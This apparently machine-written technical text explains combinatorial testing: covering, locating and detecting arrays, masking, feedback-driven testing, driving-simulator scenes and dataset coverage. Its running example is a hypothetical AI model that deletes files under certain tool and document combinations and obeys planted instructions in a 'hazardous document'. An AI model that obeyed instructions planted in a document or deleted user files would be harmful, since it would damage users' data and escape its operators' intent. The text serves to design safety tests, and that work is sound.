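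The fast method found a smallest suite in every case where an exact method had established the minimum, and it solved more than twice as many problems as the exact method. It was also compared with ACTS and five other methods, including AETG. The strongest competitors were simulated annealing and tabu search, which repeatedly alter a suite and sometimes accept a worse one to escape a dead end. The fast method found smaller suites than simulated annealing on 26 problems and than tabu search on 9, and it never returned a larger suite than either. But it ran out of time before finding any suite on 13 solvable problems, so a tester who needs an answer within half an hour might prefer tabu search.

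For another 76 problems, a preliminary check found that the constraints could not be met at all, but ACTS returned a suite for each. If the check was right, those suites must contain invalid tests. Using a separate program to check every test against the original rules takes very little time and is worthwhile whatever tool generates the suite. Checking matters most for rules that keep the assistant from running a hazardous document with real tools.

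SeqTG, the method of Yang and colleagues, handles factors with many levels by combining greedy and exact methods. It keeps most of the tests from a PICT suite, then uses integer programming to find one new test at a time, each covering as many of the uncovered pairs as possible. Pairs whose factors have many levels get more weight because they are harder to fit in later. For the assistant, a task-document pair would have a weight of 3 × 4 = 12 and an environment-task pair a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. Another integer program then removes any redundant tests. The user can also list combinations that must appear in the suite, such as a triple that caused an earlier incident.

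SeqTG's largest gains came on systems whose factors all have the same number of levels. For ten factors with ten levels each, it needed 151 tests, compared with 170 for PICT and 176 for IPOG. It did less well on some systems with mixed levels. For one five-level factor, eight three-level factors and two on/off factors, it needed 20 tests, while a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best suites found so far, needed 15. Fifteen is the minimum because the five-level factor forms 15 pairs with any three-level factor, and each test covers only one of them.

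Yang and colleagues also ran SeqTG without the weights. When all factors have the same number of levels, every pair has the same weight, so the weights should make no difference to which test is best. But for ten five-level factors, the weighted version needed 44 tests and the unweighted version 42. Evidently, the solver's choice among equally good tests can change the total by at least two. On three of the four mixed systems, the weighted version needed four to eight fewer tests, which is some evidence that the weights help there.

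The main constrained experiment used 100 random systems, each with 30 factors of 2 to 30 levels. SeqTG's suites averaged 1,089 tests, 2.4 per cent fewer than PICT's 1,116, and were no larger than PICT's for 99 of the 100 systems. Yang and colleagues compared SeqTG only with PICT because they considered PICT the only suitable tool for constraints. Serra and colleagues' comparison included several others, but on smaller systems with only on/off factors, so it remains unclear how SeqTG would compare with them.

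The running time depends on how much of PICT's suite SeqTG keeps:

| Share of PICT's tests kept | Median running time | Average reduction in suite size |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | About 5,500 seconds | About 2.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | About 35 seconds | About 1.5 per cent |

On a suite of 1,100 tests, the slower setting would remove about 32 tests but take an hour and a half of computing. If the team runs the suite only once, this saves time only when each test takes about three minutes or more. The faster setting is easier to justify, and either setting is easier to justify if the team will run the suite many times.

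Finding the best next test at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest suite. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 5G base station with four factors of four levels each, one forbidden pair and one required triple. SeqTG produced 21 tests for it, but 17 are enough. A standard orthogonal array covers each pair of levels from different factors exactly once in 16 tests, so only one test contains the forbidden pair. The tester can replace that test with two copies, changing one level of the forbidden pair in the first copy and the other level in the second, for a total of 17. The tester can also relabel the levels so that the suite includes the required triple.

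### What full coverage guarantees

Running a constrained covering array of strength *t* tests every valid *t*-way combination at least once, so if one of them always causes a failure that the oracle detects, at least one test will fail. This guarantee applies only to the factors, levels and rules in the tester's model. For example, if "foreign-language document" is a level, a Finnish document counts as covering it, even if the assistant only has trouble with Thai.

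Only test 4 in the 12-test array combines read-write tools with a foreign-language document, the pair that makes the assistant delete files, so the suite detects the problem through a single failure. Test 4 contains six pairs. Two of them, "summarise" with the live environment and the live environment with read-write tools, also occur in passing tests, which rules them out. Identifying the cause among the remaining four would take further tests, or a locating or detecting array.

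The 12 tests miss some larger combinations, since they contain only 43 of the assistant's 82 valid triples. If the assistant failed only when writing code in the live environment with read-write tools, every test would pass. The tests also leave out combinations that the rules exclude, such as the hazardous document with real tools.

Coverage is still a useful way to compare suites, including unfinished ones. Qin and colleagues generated 295,624 test suites for 32 test scenarios from open-source projects, and studied how well various measures predicted the number of faults each suite detected. The share of valid combinations that a suite covered did predict this number. Measures of how widely the tests were spread generally took less computation. Which measure works best depends on the properties of the suites. These results concern conventional software, so they don't show that the same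 measure predicts failures in a language model.

A very small suite also has little redundancy. Of the assistant's 49 valid pairs, 34 occur in only one of the 12 tests. If test 8 stops early because of an unrelated error, four pairs may go untested: "write code" with the live environment, "write code" with read-only tools, "write code" with the plain document, and read-only tools with the plain document. Low redundancy is also a problem when a combination causes harm in only some runs, because a single pass is then weak evidence of safety. Running all 48 valid tests would take four times as many runs, but each of those four pairs would occur in at least five tests.

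## Finding the combination behind a failure, and those it hides

Test 4 (summarise, live, read-write, foreign-language) failed, which leaves four pairs as possible causes of the deleted files. If the developers wrongly blamed "summarise with read-write tools" and removed write access for summaries, the assistant would still delete files when it used read-write tools with a foreign-language document to write code or send a message.

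The team can run a larger test suite from the start, designed so that the pattern of passes and failures identifies the combination that caused a failure. Or it can wait for a failure and then choose further tests to narrow down the cause.

### Locating and detecting arrays

The definitions of the larger suites use ρ(*T*), the set of tests that contain a combination *T*. For a set of combinations 𝒯, ρ(𝒯) is the set of tests that contain at least one of them. If 𝒯 is the set of all harmful combinations, then under the strict rule of Jin and colleagues, the tests in ρ(𝒯) fail and the rest pass. The tester sees which tests failed and has to infer 𝒯 from that.

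Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary defined two kinds of suite for this purpose in 2008. Both require the tester to choose in advance the number of factors in each harmful combination, *t*, and the number of harmful combinations, *d*.

- A (*d*, *t*)-*locating array* gives different results for different culprits. If 𝒯₁ and 𝒯₂ are different sets of *d* combinations of strength *t*, then ρ(𝒯₁) ≠ ρ(𝒯₂).
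- A (*d*, *t*)-*detecting array* clears every harmless combination. If 𝒯 is a set of *d* combinations of strength *t*, and *T* is another combination of that strength, then ρ(*T*) is not contained in ρ(𝒯). At least one test therefore contains *T* and nothing harmful, and it passes.

With a locating array, the tester looks for the set of *d* combinations that would produce exactly the observed failures. With a detecting array, the tester just has to list the combinations that occur only in failed tests, which *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) says may be faster.

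Constraints make both definitions too strict. For example, simulated tools require the isolated environment, so any valid test that contains "summarise with simulated tools" also contains "summarise with isolated". If the second pair is harmful, every valid test containing the first will also fail. The constrained versions use only valid tests and exempt combinations that no valid test could separate. Jin and Tsuchiya describe the constrained locating array as a "best effort" variant. Such an array always exists, because the set of all valid tests qualifies.

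Jin and colleagues give examples of each array for the shopping app, and therefore for the assistant:

| Purpose | Tests if the rules are ignored | Tests if the rules are obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every pair | 13 | 12 |
| Locate one harmful pair | 19 | 17 |
| Detect one harmful pair | 24 | 24 |

The locating array has 17 tests, five more than the covering array. The file-deleting assistant again fails one test, this time with the task "write code". The 16 tests that pass contain every other pair in the failed test, so the cause must be the pair of read-write tools and a foreign-language document.

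A detecting array is larger because one test may not be enough to clear a pair. Each test of the assistant contains six pairs, and any of the other five could make it fail. The pair therefore has to appear again alongside different pairs, unless the rules make that impossible.

The number of tests needed also rises with *d*. The mobile phone example has 31 valid tests. Jin and Tsuchiya need 15 of them to locate one harmful combination of at most two factors, and 28 to locate up to two such combinations.

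### When there are more faults than assumed

Nobody knows in advance how many harmful combinations a system has, so it matters what happens when *d* is too small. Jin and colleagues compare two cases that a locating array for one harmful pair cannot tell apart. In case 1, the only harmful pair is "summarise" with the isolated environment. In case 2, there are two harmful pairs: "summarise" with simulated tools, and "summarise" with the long document. All the pairs involve "summarise", so only the tests with that task can fail. The 17-test array has five of them:

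| Environment | Tools | Document | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isolated | simulated | plain | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | simulated | hazardous | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | read-only | long | Fail | Fail |
| live | read-only | foreign-language | Pass | Pass |
| live | read-write | plain | Pass | Pass |

The results are identical in both cases. Since the tester assumed a single harmful pair, the only explanation that fits is "summarise" with the isolated environment. That is correct in case 1, but in case 2 the tester blames a harmless pair and rules out both harmful ones.

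The 24-test detecting array has eight tests with "summarise", and they separate the cases:

| Environment | Tools | Document | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isolated | simulated | plain | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | simulated | long | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | simulated | hazardous | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | read-only | long | Fail | Fail |
| isolated | read-write | foreign-language | Fail | Pass |
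| live | read-only | foreign-language | Pass | Pass |
| live | read-write | plain | Pass | Pass |
| live | read-write | long | Pass | Fail |

In case 2, three pairs occur only in failed tests: the two harmful pairs and "summarise" with the hazardous document. The third pair is a false alarm that the rules make unavoidable. The hazardous document requires simulated tools, so every valid test that combines it with "summarise" also contains a harmful pair.

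Testing with a detecting array never rules out a harmful combination of strength *t*, however many there are, because the array contains every valid combination of that strength and any test with a harmful one fails. With more than *d* faults, the list of suspects may include too many harmless combinations, but a tester can investigate those further. For safety testing, suspecting a harmless combination is better than missing a harmful one. This is also why Jin and colleagues consider it natural to set *d* low in practice, and they use *d* = 1 in their experiments.

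This protection doesn't extend to *t*. Suppose the assistant fails only when it writes code in the live environment with read-write tools. Two of the 24 tests fail, but every pair in them also occurs in a test that passes, so the list of suspects is empty. The tester can at least tell from the empty list that the cause isn't a pair. Other triples might not appear in any test.

### What these arrays cost to build

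Jin and colleagues prove that a covering array of strength *t* + *d* can serve as a detecting array. The proof is short for one harmful pair *H* and a harmless pair *T*. If *T* can be cleared, some valid test contains *T* but not *H*, so this test differs from *H* in the level of at least one of *H*'s factors. Adding that level to *T* gives a valid combination of at most three factors that excludes *H*. A covering array of strength 3 must have a test containing this combination, and that test passes, which clears *T*.

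For the assistant, strength 3 takes at least 30 tests, six more than the detecting array. The fast construction method of Jin and colleagues therefore starts from such a covering array and tries to delete tests in random order. It keeps a test only if deleting it would leave some combination that can no longer be cleared. They compared this with a solver that searches for ever smaller arrays, using 27 benchmark systems, *d* = 1, *t* = 2 and a limit of 30 minutes. A few of the results show the range:

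| System | Factors | Valid pairs | Solver | Fast method (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 102 | 12 tests in 2.6 seconds | 12 tests in 0.08 seconds |
| Movies app | 13 | 211 | 9 tests in 6.4 seconds | 10 tests in 0.10 seconds |
| Banking | 5 | 102 | 25 tests in 26 minutes | 36 tests in 0.13 seconds |
| Healthcare | 35 | 5,707 | None found | 228 tests in 19 seconds |
| Insurance | 14 | 4,573 | None found | 1,971 tests in 134 seconds |

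The solver established the minimum for only three systems and found no array for 18. The fast method found arrays for all 27, taking less than five seconds for 23 of them. Jin and colleagues describe its arrays as minimum or near-minimum, which holds for the three systems whose minimum is known but not for the banking system, where the solver found an array with 11 fewer tests. If each test takes a person an hour to judge, 26 minutes of computing to save 11 tests is worthwhile.

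Theory gives little help in judging the size of the larger arrays. According to *Disjoint spread systems and fault location*, the smallest possible sizes are unknown even for locating one faulty level of one factor. The experiments measured only the arrays' size and build time. Jin and colleagues leave applying constrained detecting arrays to real programs for future work, so their results don't show how often real faults fit the assumptions.

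### When no permitted test can tell two suspects apart

Suppose the assistant obeys the planted instructions in the hazardous document in all three valid tests that contain it, one for each task. Two possible causes are the hazardous document combined with the isolated environment and the hazardous document combined with simulated tools. The rules require both the environment and the tools whenever this document is present, so the two combinations occur in exactly the same valid tests. Jin and colleagues call such combinations *indistinguishable*. Running all 48 valid tests, any number of times, would not show which one causes the failure.

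The same three tests also fit a third possible cause, the document by itself. The cause matters to anyone deciding whether to release the assistant. If the document alone causes the failure, an attacker who emails it to the live assistant will succeed. If the assistant obeys only because simulated tools make the situation look like a harmless exercise, the live system may be safe, and the test results fit this explanation too.

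To separate them, the team would have to change the rules. It could allow a milder version of the forbidden test, with read-write tools on copied files, and run the hazardous document in isolation without simulated tools. A pass would rule out both the document alone and its pairing with the isolated environment, leaving simulated tools as part of the cause. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the combination of read-write tools and the hazardous document could also have caused it. Even so, it would show that simulated tools aren't necessary for the failure and would be a strong reason to keep such documents away from the live assistant.

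In a weaker but much more common form of the problem, one pair always occurs with a second, which also occurs without the first. "Summarise with simulated tools" and "summarise with isolated" are related in this way. The assistant has 31 such relations between pairs, counting an indistinguishable couple twice. When the second pair in such a relation is harmful, no test can show that the first is harmless. Assuming that only one pair is harmful resolves the doubt, unless the two are fully indistinguishable.

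The effect of constraints varies widely between systems. In the car benchmark, 1,487 of the 10,302 possible relations between two pairs are of this kind, about 14 per cent. In one of the healthcare systems, the share is below 0.1 per cent. A tester can calculate these relations from the rules before running any tests, and so learn which questions they won't be able to answer by testing.

### Following up one failure at a time

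The other approach is to run an ordinary covering array and investigate only if something fails. This is called *adaptive* testing because earlier results determine which tests come next. In a simple version, the tester takes a failing test and changes one factor to another level that keeps the test valid. If the new test still fails, the old level wasn't necessary and the tester keeps the change. Otherwise, the tester restores the old level. Repeating this for every factor leaves a combination in which every remaining level matters.

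Applied to test 4, the procedure goes as follows:

| Change | New test | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task to "write code" | write code, live, read-write, foreign-language | Fail | Keep the change |
| Environment to isolated | write code, isolated, read-write, foreign-language | Fail | Keep the change |
| Tools to simulated | write code, isolated, simulated, foreign-language | Pass | Restore read-write |
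| Document to long | write code, isolated, read-write, long | Pass | Restore foreign-language |

The two restored levels, read-write tools and a foreign-language document, are the cause. The last two tests are already in the covering array as tests 5 and 7, so the team only has to run two new ones. That makes 14 tests, compared with 17 for the locating array and 24 for the detecting array. If no test in the covering array fails, the team stops at 12.

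When there are many factors, it is faster to change several at once. Changing the panel's 34 switches one at a time could take 34 tests. A tester can instead put the changes in a fixed order and use repeated halving to find the change at which the failure disappears. This identifies one of the responsible switches in at most six tests, and a second round identifies another, so finding a harmful pair takes about a dozen tests. The method works only if the new settings don't cause failures of their own.

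The same weakness affects single changes. If a new level triggers a different failure, the tester will wrongly keep the change and may find the cause of the second failure instead of the first. Recording how each test failed makes this easier to notice. The tester may also have to start again for each unrelated failure in the suite, whereas the size of a fixed array doesn't depend on the results.

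Jin and colleagues emphasise that all the tests in a fixed array can run in parallel. If each test takes an hour and the team has enough machines, the 24-test array takes one hour. The adaptive route takes an hour for the covering array and then one more for each follow-up test, three hours in all. It uses less computing but makes the team wait longer. Which route takes less work overall depends on how many tests are likely to fail and whether people have to judge the results. Both assume that a test gives the same result every time, because otherwise a harmful combination that passes one test by chance can be wrongly ruled out.

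Constraints can block some of the changes. In test 4, the tester can't switch directly from read-write to simulated tools, because simulated tools don't exist on the live system. Changing the environment to isolated first makes the switch possible.

The hazardous document limits what the tester can learn, whatever the order of the tests. Starting from test 2 (summarise, isolated, simulated, hazardous), the tester can change the task or the document. While the hazardous document is present, changing the environment to live or changing the tools would break a rule. If replacing the document makes the failure disappear, the document is part of the cause, but the tester can't find out whether the environment or the tools are as well. Adaptive testing therefore leaves the same pairs indistinguishable as the fixed arrays do.

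### Combinations hidden behind a failure

All these methods assume that running a test exercises every combination in it. Now suppose the assistant refuses to do anything whenever it is in the live environment with read-write tools. In the 12-test array, this happens in tests 4 and 12. Both stop before the assistant has touched the document, so they reveal nothing except the refusal. Some of their other pairs occur elsewhere in the suite, but eight do not:

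| Test | Pairs that no other test examines |
|---|---|
| 4 | Summarise with read-write; summarise with foreign-language; live with foreign-language; read-write with foreign-language |
| 12 | Send a message with live; send a message with read-write; send a message with plain; read-write with plain |

The suite contains all 49 valid pairs, so coverage is nominally complete. But apart from the pair that triggers the refusal, the tests have examined only 40 of the remaining 48. The pair that makes the assistant delete files is among the eight unexamined pairs, so the suite would no longer find that fault. This is *masking*, where a test contains a combination but something else hides its effect.

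The oracle determines what the tester notices. A script that checks for missing files will record a refusal as a pass, because nothing was deleted. This error is particularly damaging for a detecting array, which uses passes to rule out suspected combinations. In the 24-test array, three tests combine read-write tools with a foreign-language document. Two are live and end in a refusal, while the third is isolated and deletes a file. If the refusals count as passes, they rule out the pair that caused the deletion, and the tester has one failure with no suspected combinations left to explain it.

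Counting refusals as failures works better here. The array then produces three suspect combinations: live with read-write tools, read-write tools with a foreign-language document, and "summarise" with read-write tools. The first two are the true causes, and one more test (summarise, isolated, read-write, plain) would rule out the third. Better still, the oracle can record a refusal as a separate outcome, so that it isn't confused with safe behaviour or a deleted file.

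### Removing the mask

Dumlu, Yılmaz and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing*, propose a remedy that finds the likely cause of masking, avoids it and tests the hidden combinations again. On the assistant, it would conclude that live with read-write tools causes the refusal and treat that pair as forbidden from then on. The eight hidden pairs then need three new tests:

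| Task | Environment | Tools | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | isolated | read-write | foreign-language |
| send a message | isolated | read-write | plain |
| send a message | live | read-only | foreign-language |

The test in the top row deletes a file and so exposes the fault that the refusal had hidden.

Dumlu (2011), in *Feedback Driven Adaptive Combinatorial Testing*, a master's thesis on the same method, describes the process in detail. It was designed for programs with many settings, where testers run a whole collection of test scripts on each configuration. A setting that stops one script may not affect another, so the method keeps separate constraints for each script. It repeats five steps:

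1. Generate configurations that cover every valid combination of *t* settings for each script.
2. Run the scripts.
3. Look for combinations of settings that predict the failures.
4. Work out which combinations each script has really tested.
5. Forbid the suspected causes for the scripts they affect, and generate new configurations for whatever remains untested.

The third step uses a *classification tree*, which repeatedly splits the results by whichever setting best separates failures from passes. The method accepts a suspected cause only if it scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high when the cause predicts most failures and few of its predictions are wrong.

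The fourth step replaces ordinary coverage with a stricter count. It counts a combination as tested by a script if the script passed with it, if the combination is a suspected cause of failure, or if the script failed for a reason that seems unrelated to the settings. The last condition can count hidden combinations as tested, since an unrelated crash can hide combinations too. Dumlu includes it because trying more configurations may not stop such a crash.

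### How much feedback recovered

Dumlu tried the method on the database system MySQL, with 23 settings and 738 test scripts. Matching every valid pair of settings with every script it is valid for gives 961,795 items to test. An ordinary pairwise array with 20 configurations left 55 per cent of these items untested. An outdated encryption setting stopped 11 of the 20 configurations from compiling, and many scripts skipped configurations that lacked something they needed.

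The encryption problem had been hiding a second masking failure. MySQL also failed to compile when two text-input libraries, libedit and readline, were both switched on. In the first round, all but one of the configurations with both libraries had already failed because of the encryption setting, so the classification tree couldn't detect the pattern. The method found it in the second round, after removing the encryption problem.

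The thesis compares the method with ordinary covering arrays of higher strength, which also reduce masking because they repeat each pair in more configurations. The figures for unexamined items below refer to pairs of settings throughout:

| Method | Configurations | Unexamined items | Distinct errors found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary array, strength 2 | 20 | 525,149 | 96 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary array, strength 3 | 72 | 240,489 | 119 | 30 |
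| Ordinary array, strength 4 | 248 | 133,977 | 122 | 78 |
| Feedback, strength 2, after four rounds | 71 | 186,919 | 118 | 27 |
| Feedback, strength 2, after ten rounds | 182 | 178,794 | 118 | 49 |
| Feedback, strength 3, after four rounds | 315 | 133,636 | 125 | 117 |

Feedback reduced the unexamined items by 66 per cent compared with the ordinary pairwise array, mostly in the first four rounds. It had less of an advantage over the ordinary array of strength 3. Four rounds took about as long as that array and left 22 per cent fewer items unexamined, but found one fewer error. At strength 3, feedback matched the ordinary array of strength 4 on unexamined pairs and found three more errors, but took one and a half times as long.

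Dumlu also points out that counting skipped scripts may overstate the method's practical value, because developers who know exactly when a script will skip a configuration can specify that as a constraint in advance. The method correctly identified the constraints for about three quarters of the 298 scripts whose constraints were known. It missed others mainly because some scripts also skipped configurations at random, probably when the database took too long to start. Lowering the required score from 0.8 to 0.6 would have raised the share to 94 per cent by the fourth round, although a lower threshold could produce more false causes.

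The advantage was much larger on the compiler GCC, in a test that Dumlu describes as somewhat artificial. Each of its 14 on/off options makes the compiler stop early, for instance by printing a help message. Only one of the 16,384 configurations, the one with every option off, compiles a program completely. An ordinary strength-5 array of 133 configurations found 6 of the 14 errors and did not include the working configuration. Feedback at strength 2 found all 14 errors with 45 configurations and reached the working one in its eleventh round. The tests then exercised about 143,900 lines of code, up from 14,600. Most testers would have started with every option off, however, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly masking can defeat a covering array than of how much time the method would save.

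In a follow-up, *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*, Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of diagnosing the cause. They also compared the process with ideal cases in which the tester knows all the masking in advance. They concluded that feedback is an efficient way to work around masking without that knowledge.

Working around a failure leaves some combinations unexamined. In the three new tests of the assistant, every hidden pair appears without the refusal, but none shows what the assistant would do with a foreign-language document in the live environment with read-write tools. The refusal also prevents harm in use as long as it is reliable, but if an update removes it, the assistant will start deleting files on the live system. The method never removes a constraint it has added, and Dumlu did not study what happens when developers fix the underlying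 problem. The team should therefore keep a list of the tests that ended in a refusal and rerun them whenever the assistant's behaviour changes, using copies of the live files if possible.

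## Testing named conditions in images, driving scenes and datasets

Someone has to name the conditions in a photograph before a test can combine them, because a photograph has no settings like the assistant's tool permissions. For a pedestrian detector that fails on rainy nights, those conditions are rain and darkness. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, the page of a joint project with Virginia Tech, lists lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals, other vehicles, road markings and signs among the things a self-driving car must deal with. For a model that reads X-rays, the factors might be the patient's age and sex and the make of the machine.

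With a simulator, testers can use a covering array to choose which combinations of these factors to create as scenes. If they can only collect images, they can measure which combinations the images contain.

### Cutting continuous conditions into levels

Some conditions, such as the type of road user, have a short list of possible values. Speed, brightness and age are continuous. When a tester divides them into levels, testing one value counts as covering the whole level. For example, an X-ray dataset can cover the level "under 18" without including any infants.

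Suppose a tester divides walking speeds from 0 to 8 km/h into four equal levels and tests the middle of each: 1, 3, 5 and 7 km/h. If a car brakes too late only for pedestrians who pass a white car at 5.5 to 6 km/h, every test passes and the fault is missed, even though coverage is complete. Drawing a new random speed from the level for each test helps, but a draw from the 4–6 km/h level has only a one in four chance of landing in the dangerous range. A suite that combines that level with a white car twice therefore has a 44 per cent chance of finding the fault. Finer levels also help but require more tests. Going from four levels to eight for two such factors raises the minimum number of tests from 16 to 64.

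Testers also divide a dataset into quarters, so that each level holds the same number of images. The range of values in each level therefore depends on the dataset. If a team divided daytime and night-time images by brightness separately, both sets would have a "brightest quarter", and the two would appear to cover the same levels of brightness.

### Choosing scenes for a simulator

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, combined a covering array with a search over continuous values. Their framework, Sim-ATAV, tests a simulated self-driving car on a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. Another car has stopped for two people at a crossing, and a third pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses in front of the self-driving car and then turns back. The scene has 16 factors:

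| Factors | Levels of each |
|---|---|
| Colours of five cars | 5 |
| Models of the same five cars | 5 |
| Colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers | 5 |
| Fog | 2 |
| Self-driving car's starting position, one parked car's position, pedestrian's speed | 4, cut from continuous values |

These levels allow 31.25 billion scenes, but 47 are enough to cover all 2,562 pairs. Colours are included because a neural network may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties.

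Each simulation gets a score for how well the car kept to the rule that it must not hit anything while moving. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and strongly negative if it crashed at speed. Crashes were easy to find because the car had a simple controller, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for scores near zero, which mean a near miss or a very slow collision. Such cases show designers where safe behaviour ends. The search has three steps:

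1. Run the 47 scenes from the covering array.
2. Take the scene with the score closest to zero. Keep its colours, models and fog, and vary the three continuous values by simulated annealing for 50 simulations.
3. Repeat the second step with the next-best scene, until the total reaches 200 simulations.

In one of the array's scenes, the detector failed to recognise a white car ahead, but the self-driving car steered around it. The search kept the colours, models and fog unchanged and found positions and speeds at which the same kind of detection failure led to a rear-end collision. The first scene is also an example of masking, because an oracle that checks only for collisions would record it as a pass.

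Over 20 trials, this method came closest to zero on average. An array followed by random continuous values came second, and a fully random search came last. However, the experiment didn't test random scenes followed by simulated annealing, so it doesn't show how much the array contributed to the best result. The second stage has only 153 simulations, enough for four of the 47 scenes. If a dangerous mix of colours happened to look safe in the first stage, the search would probably never return to it.

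*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali et al., 2019) added radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and set separate requirements for the sensors and the whole car. For example, the car might have to classify a road user correctly within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. Such a requirement lets a tester notice when the system misses a white car, even if the self-driving car avoids hitting it, and search specifically for sensor errors that lead to crashes.

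### Conflicts between driver-assistance functions

Car engineers use "feature" differently, to mean a function such as cruise control. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues studied a system with four such features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These features can give conflicting commands. If the car ahead speeds up to get through a changing traffic light, cruise control may signal the car to follow while sign recognition signals it to brake. A separate piece of code, the integration component, selects which command to carry out.

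The test inputs are the positions and speeds of the cars and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign, and ten levels of fog. Most of these are continuous, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a genetic algorithm rather than dividing them into levels. Recombining tests can produce invalid ones, such as one with the leading car behind the self-driving car. The program replaces the invalid values with random ones from the permitted range.

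The search has a separate goal for each pairing of a branch in the integration code with one of five safety requirements. It scores every test against every goal:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | The test did not run this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | The branch ran, but the code did not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The code issued a less safe command, but the car still met the requirement |
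| 0 | The car broke the requirement |

For each goal not yet reached, the search keeps the test with the lowest score and builds new tests from it. The middle steps direct the search towards conflicts. If the code followed the pedestrian protection feature and the car still hit someone, the fault is probably in that feature itself.

To confirm a failure, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues reran the test with only the function responsible for the requirement switched on. They counted an interaction failure if the full system broke the requirement and the single function did not. A covering array does not include this comparison by itself.

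They tried the search on two versions of the system from the car supplier IEE, whose engineers had written different rules for resolving the conflicts they knew about. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 runs:

| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe overrides and safety requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
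| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every run executed all branches of the integration code, even the runs that found almost no failures, so full code coverage was a poor sign of safety here. IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures. They had not known about any of them, agreed that feature interactions had caused them, and found ways to change the rules to prevent them. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* addresses how to fix such failures automatically.

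The search needs access to the integration code and isn't guaranteed to test any particular combination, so a conflict may still exist even if it finds nothing in 12 hours. The experiment compared ways of guiding one search algorithm, so it doesn't show whether a covering array followed by a search, as in Sim-ATAV, would have found more.

### Several objects in one picture

A method called LV-CIT applies combinatorial testing to multi-label classifiers, which list all the objects they recognise in a picture. A tester can treat each object as an on/off factor. With ten objects, the six-test array from the beginning would require one picture with all ten and five pictures with four each.

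Crowded pictures may be unrealistic, so suppose the tester allows at most three objects in each. Each of the ten objects must appear with all nine others, but a picture has room for only two of them alongside it, so each object must appear in at least five pictures. That makes at least 50 appearances in total, which requires at least 17 pictures. A set of 17 pictures can show every pair together, and it also covers the cases where one or both objects of a pair are absent.

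The tester can make these pictures by pasting cut-out objects onto a background. The tester knows which objects are there, so the classifier's output is easy to check. But the classifier may fail because of a visible edge or an odd size rather than the combination. Pasting each object alone onto the same background helps tell these causes apart.

### Measuring what a dataset contains

Many teams can't create new inputs, but they can still count the combinations in the images or patient records they have. For a dataset *D*, let *D*ᵗ be the set of *t*-way combinations that occur in it, and let *U*ᵗ be the set of all valid *t*-way combinations. The *combinatorial coverage* of *D* is |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|, where the bars denote the size of a set.

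*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets, to help predict how a model trained on one will perform on the other. If *S* is the training data and *T* the deployment data, the *set-difference coverage* of *T* relative to *S* is the share of combinations in *T* that are absent from *S*. It is written |*T*ᵗ \ *S*ᵗ| / |*T*ᵗ|, where the backslash means "without". A high value means a poor match.

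An invented example has two kinds of lighting, two kinds of weather and three kinds of road user:

| Lighting | Weather | Road user | Training images | Deployment images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | clear | car | 4,000 | 600 |
| day | clear | pedestrian | 2,000 | 0 |
| day | clear | cyclist | 1,000 | 0 |
| day | rain | car | 1,000 | 0 |
| day | rain | pedestrian | 500 | 0 |
| day | rain | cyclist | 0 | 20 |
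| night | clear | car | 1,000 | 0 |
| night | clear | pedestrian | 500 | 300 |
| night | rain | car | 0 | 80 |

There are 16 possible pairs of levels. The training images cover 13 of them, or 81 per cent, and lack night with rain, night with cyclists, and rain with cyclists. The deployment images contain 12 pairs. Two of these, night with rain and rain with cyclists, are absent from training, so the set-difference coverage is 2/12, or about 17 per cent. In the other direction, 3 of the 13 training pairs, or 23 per cent, are absent from deployment.

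An overall coverage percentage can hide a poorly covered pair of factors. In the NIST draft *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) give an example with four on/off factors. The tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79 per cent, but only two of the four possible for one pair of factors. They therefore recommend also looking at the lowest coverage for any pair of factors.

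### An experiment with rotated digits

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* is an early test of whether set-difference coverage predicts errors. The researchers trained a classifier on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its ink density (four levels), and its position in a compressed representation learned by a second network and divided into 25 squares. An image was "uncovered" if at least one of its six pairs of factor levels was absent from the training data.

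| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Rotated pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

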